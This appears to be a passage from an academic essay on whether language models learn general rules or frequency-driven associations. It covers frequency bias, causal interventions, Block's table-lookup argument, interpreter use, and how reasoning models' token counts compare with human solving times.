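Large countries tend to be mentioned more often, so choosing the familiar name can look like knowledge. Asking for the smaller country distinguishes familiarity from knowledge. At the earliest training stage tested, the number of mentions was the best predictor of OLMo-2 32B's choices on 15 of 18 types of question. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the familiar name is usually wrong. Later in training, the position of the options usually became the best predictor, and then, on the tasks the model learned, the true values did.

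In small models trained from scratch, the early preference for familiar names almost disappeared when all the names were about equally common, which is good evidence that frequency had caused it. With natural frequencies, a smaller preference remained even after a model had learned the task. Familiar wrong answers do not rule out the use of a rule, because a decoder that applies a rule with some noise could reasonably write "queen" for "quern" when it is uncertain, since "queen" is the more common word.

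**A new rule.** Someone who can apply rules to variables should need only one statement of a new one. Needing examples as well is a bad sign only if the statement was clear. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) compares models with an ideal learner that weighs a description against examples. The ideal weights follow a simple formula. If the description carries as much information as $c$ examples, its weight after $n$ examples is

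$$\frac{c}{c+n}$$

If a vague task description counts as much as four examples, it gets half the weight after four examples and a fifth after sixteen. An exact rule should keep nearly all its weight however many examples follow. The instruction "Add in base 9" is exact, so the sixteen examples should hardly have helped GPT-4.

Repeating a rule correctly also doesn't show that a model can apply it. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts according to a concept and another infer the concept from the labels. Because the second model could produce words that sound like the concept without being able to apply it, they tested the inferred description on new texts. A supposedly new rule may also be familiar from practice during reinforcement learning.

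Under the rule account, accuracy on short inputs predicts accuracy on long ones. For example, a model that makes an error on 1% of steps should solve 61% of 50-step problems. A score of 5% would mean that the error rate had risen or that the method no longer applied. A shortage of working memory could have the same effect, so a sudden failure does not prove that the model lacked a rule.

A longer input does not always require more steps. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 found the largest number in a list with near-perfect accuracy, and its token use levelled off as the lists grew. A network can make many comparisons at once, so this task does not test whether it can carry out a long sequence of steps.

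**Causal interventions.** Changing a variable inside a model is the most direct of the six tests, as the flip rates of small models showed. Huang and colleagues looked for internal features that affect a model's answers on their artificial comparison task. In a model that had learned the task, a single direction in the hidden state encoded the order of all the tokens. Such features were clearer in larger models and in those that had seen the task more often, and they were associated with high accuracy on new items. Frequent training on the task gave these models a general solution rather than more memorized answers.

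A search through many directions may find one that can change the answer but that the model does not normally use. Researchers should therefore test any direction they find on items not used in the search. Repeating the intervention on common and rare items would also be useful. If it works equally well on both, one mechanism probably handles both, and any remaining gap in accuracy must arise before or after that mechanism.

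### Right answers from a table

The first five observations concern only a model's answers, and an old argument in philosophy holds that no such evidence can be enough. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined programmers who list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are sensible. The list is finite because English has a limited number of words and people type at a limited speed. When someone types a sentence, a simple machine picks a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further sentence, it picks a conversation that matches everything typed so far and again types the next line. The machine could hold a sensible conversation on any subject, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

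Block also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. His moves are as good as a grandmaster's, so an observer can tell that he contributes nothing only by looking at his method.

The usual reply is that such a table could not exist. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, cites Copeland and Proudfoot, who argue that it would be too big to build or search. Even if a person typed only 100 words in the hour and chose each from ten possibilities, there would be $10^{100}$ possible inputs, compared with about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. McDermott also cites Dowe and Hajek's proposal that any test of intelligence should limit a program's size, so that the program has to compress what it knows about the world.

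This reply works only if the test is large enough. A language model could store every two-digit sum, but not the roughly $10^{40}$ sums of two twenty-digit numbers. Even reliable answers to those would not show that it has a single rule. A collection of partial rules, like the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found, also takes far less space than a table.

McDermott rejects Block's conclusion for another reason. Programmers often speed up a program by calculating its results in advance and storing them. If a program could model a human mind, the same method could in principle turn it into Block's table automatically. McDermott argues that we could not then simply assume the table lacked the original program's intelligence. An arithmetic table made this way would contain answers calculated by a rule, but it would have no variable for an experimenter to change.

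### Models that call other programs

Many current models can write a program and have an interpreter run it. An interpreter applies exact rules to any values, so the model and the interpreter together form a symbolic system in Newell and Simon's sense. This is true even if the network chose the program because it resembled one in its training text.

Such a system could pass several of the six tests without revealing much about the network. A short program with the base as a variable can add numbers of any length in any base, so base 9 would be no harder than base 8. Changing the 9 in the program to a 7 would change the answer to match, which is the result researchers look for when they intervene inside a network. A model that passed Verma's formulas to a conventional solver would get them all right, and their difficulty would affect only the solver's running time.

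A network that uses an interpreter still has to turn the problem into a program, and frequency can affect that step. Testers can score the program separately from its output, or compare the model's accuracy with and without the interpreter. A person who needs correct sums can rely on the whole system, but researchers who want to know what the network learned in training have to test it alone.

### Time and tokens

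Accuracy measures only the outcome of an attempt. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, June 2026) compared how long people spent on problems with how many tokens reasoning models used on them. The main test was 400 ARC puzzles, which use coloured grids. Models tended to write more on the puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30.

On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas models wrote more when they failed. Some people seem to have given up early. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait", than successful ones of the same length. Giving up early and failing after a long attempt both score zero, so scores alone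 don't show this difference.

Neither pattern fits a system that runs one fixed procedure, because an error in such a procedure would not usually change its length. Failed attempts could be longer because the solver keeps searching for a familiar solution without finding one, or keeps checking a rule that does not fit. Wang had only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the comparison partly reflects differences in how much each model writes. In another task, on relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately.

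Token counts also need controls. People take longer on puzzles with more text to read, so *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) removes the effect of prompt length before comparing people with models. On very hard problems, token use may stop rising. In *MentisOculi* (2026), people spent more time on harder visual puzzles, while Gemini 3's token use did not increase over the three hardest levels. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 84,300 tokens on the easiest level of problems and 73,900 on the hardest, possibly because it abandoned unpromising approaches sooner. Output limits can also distort the comparison. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, a reasoning model in Verma's study used more tokens on the formulas that were easier for the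 solver, but the difference was not significant when Verma doubled the limit.
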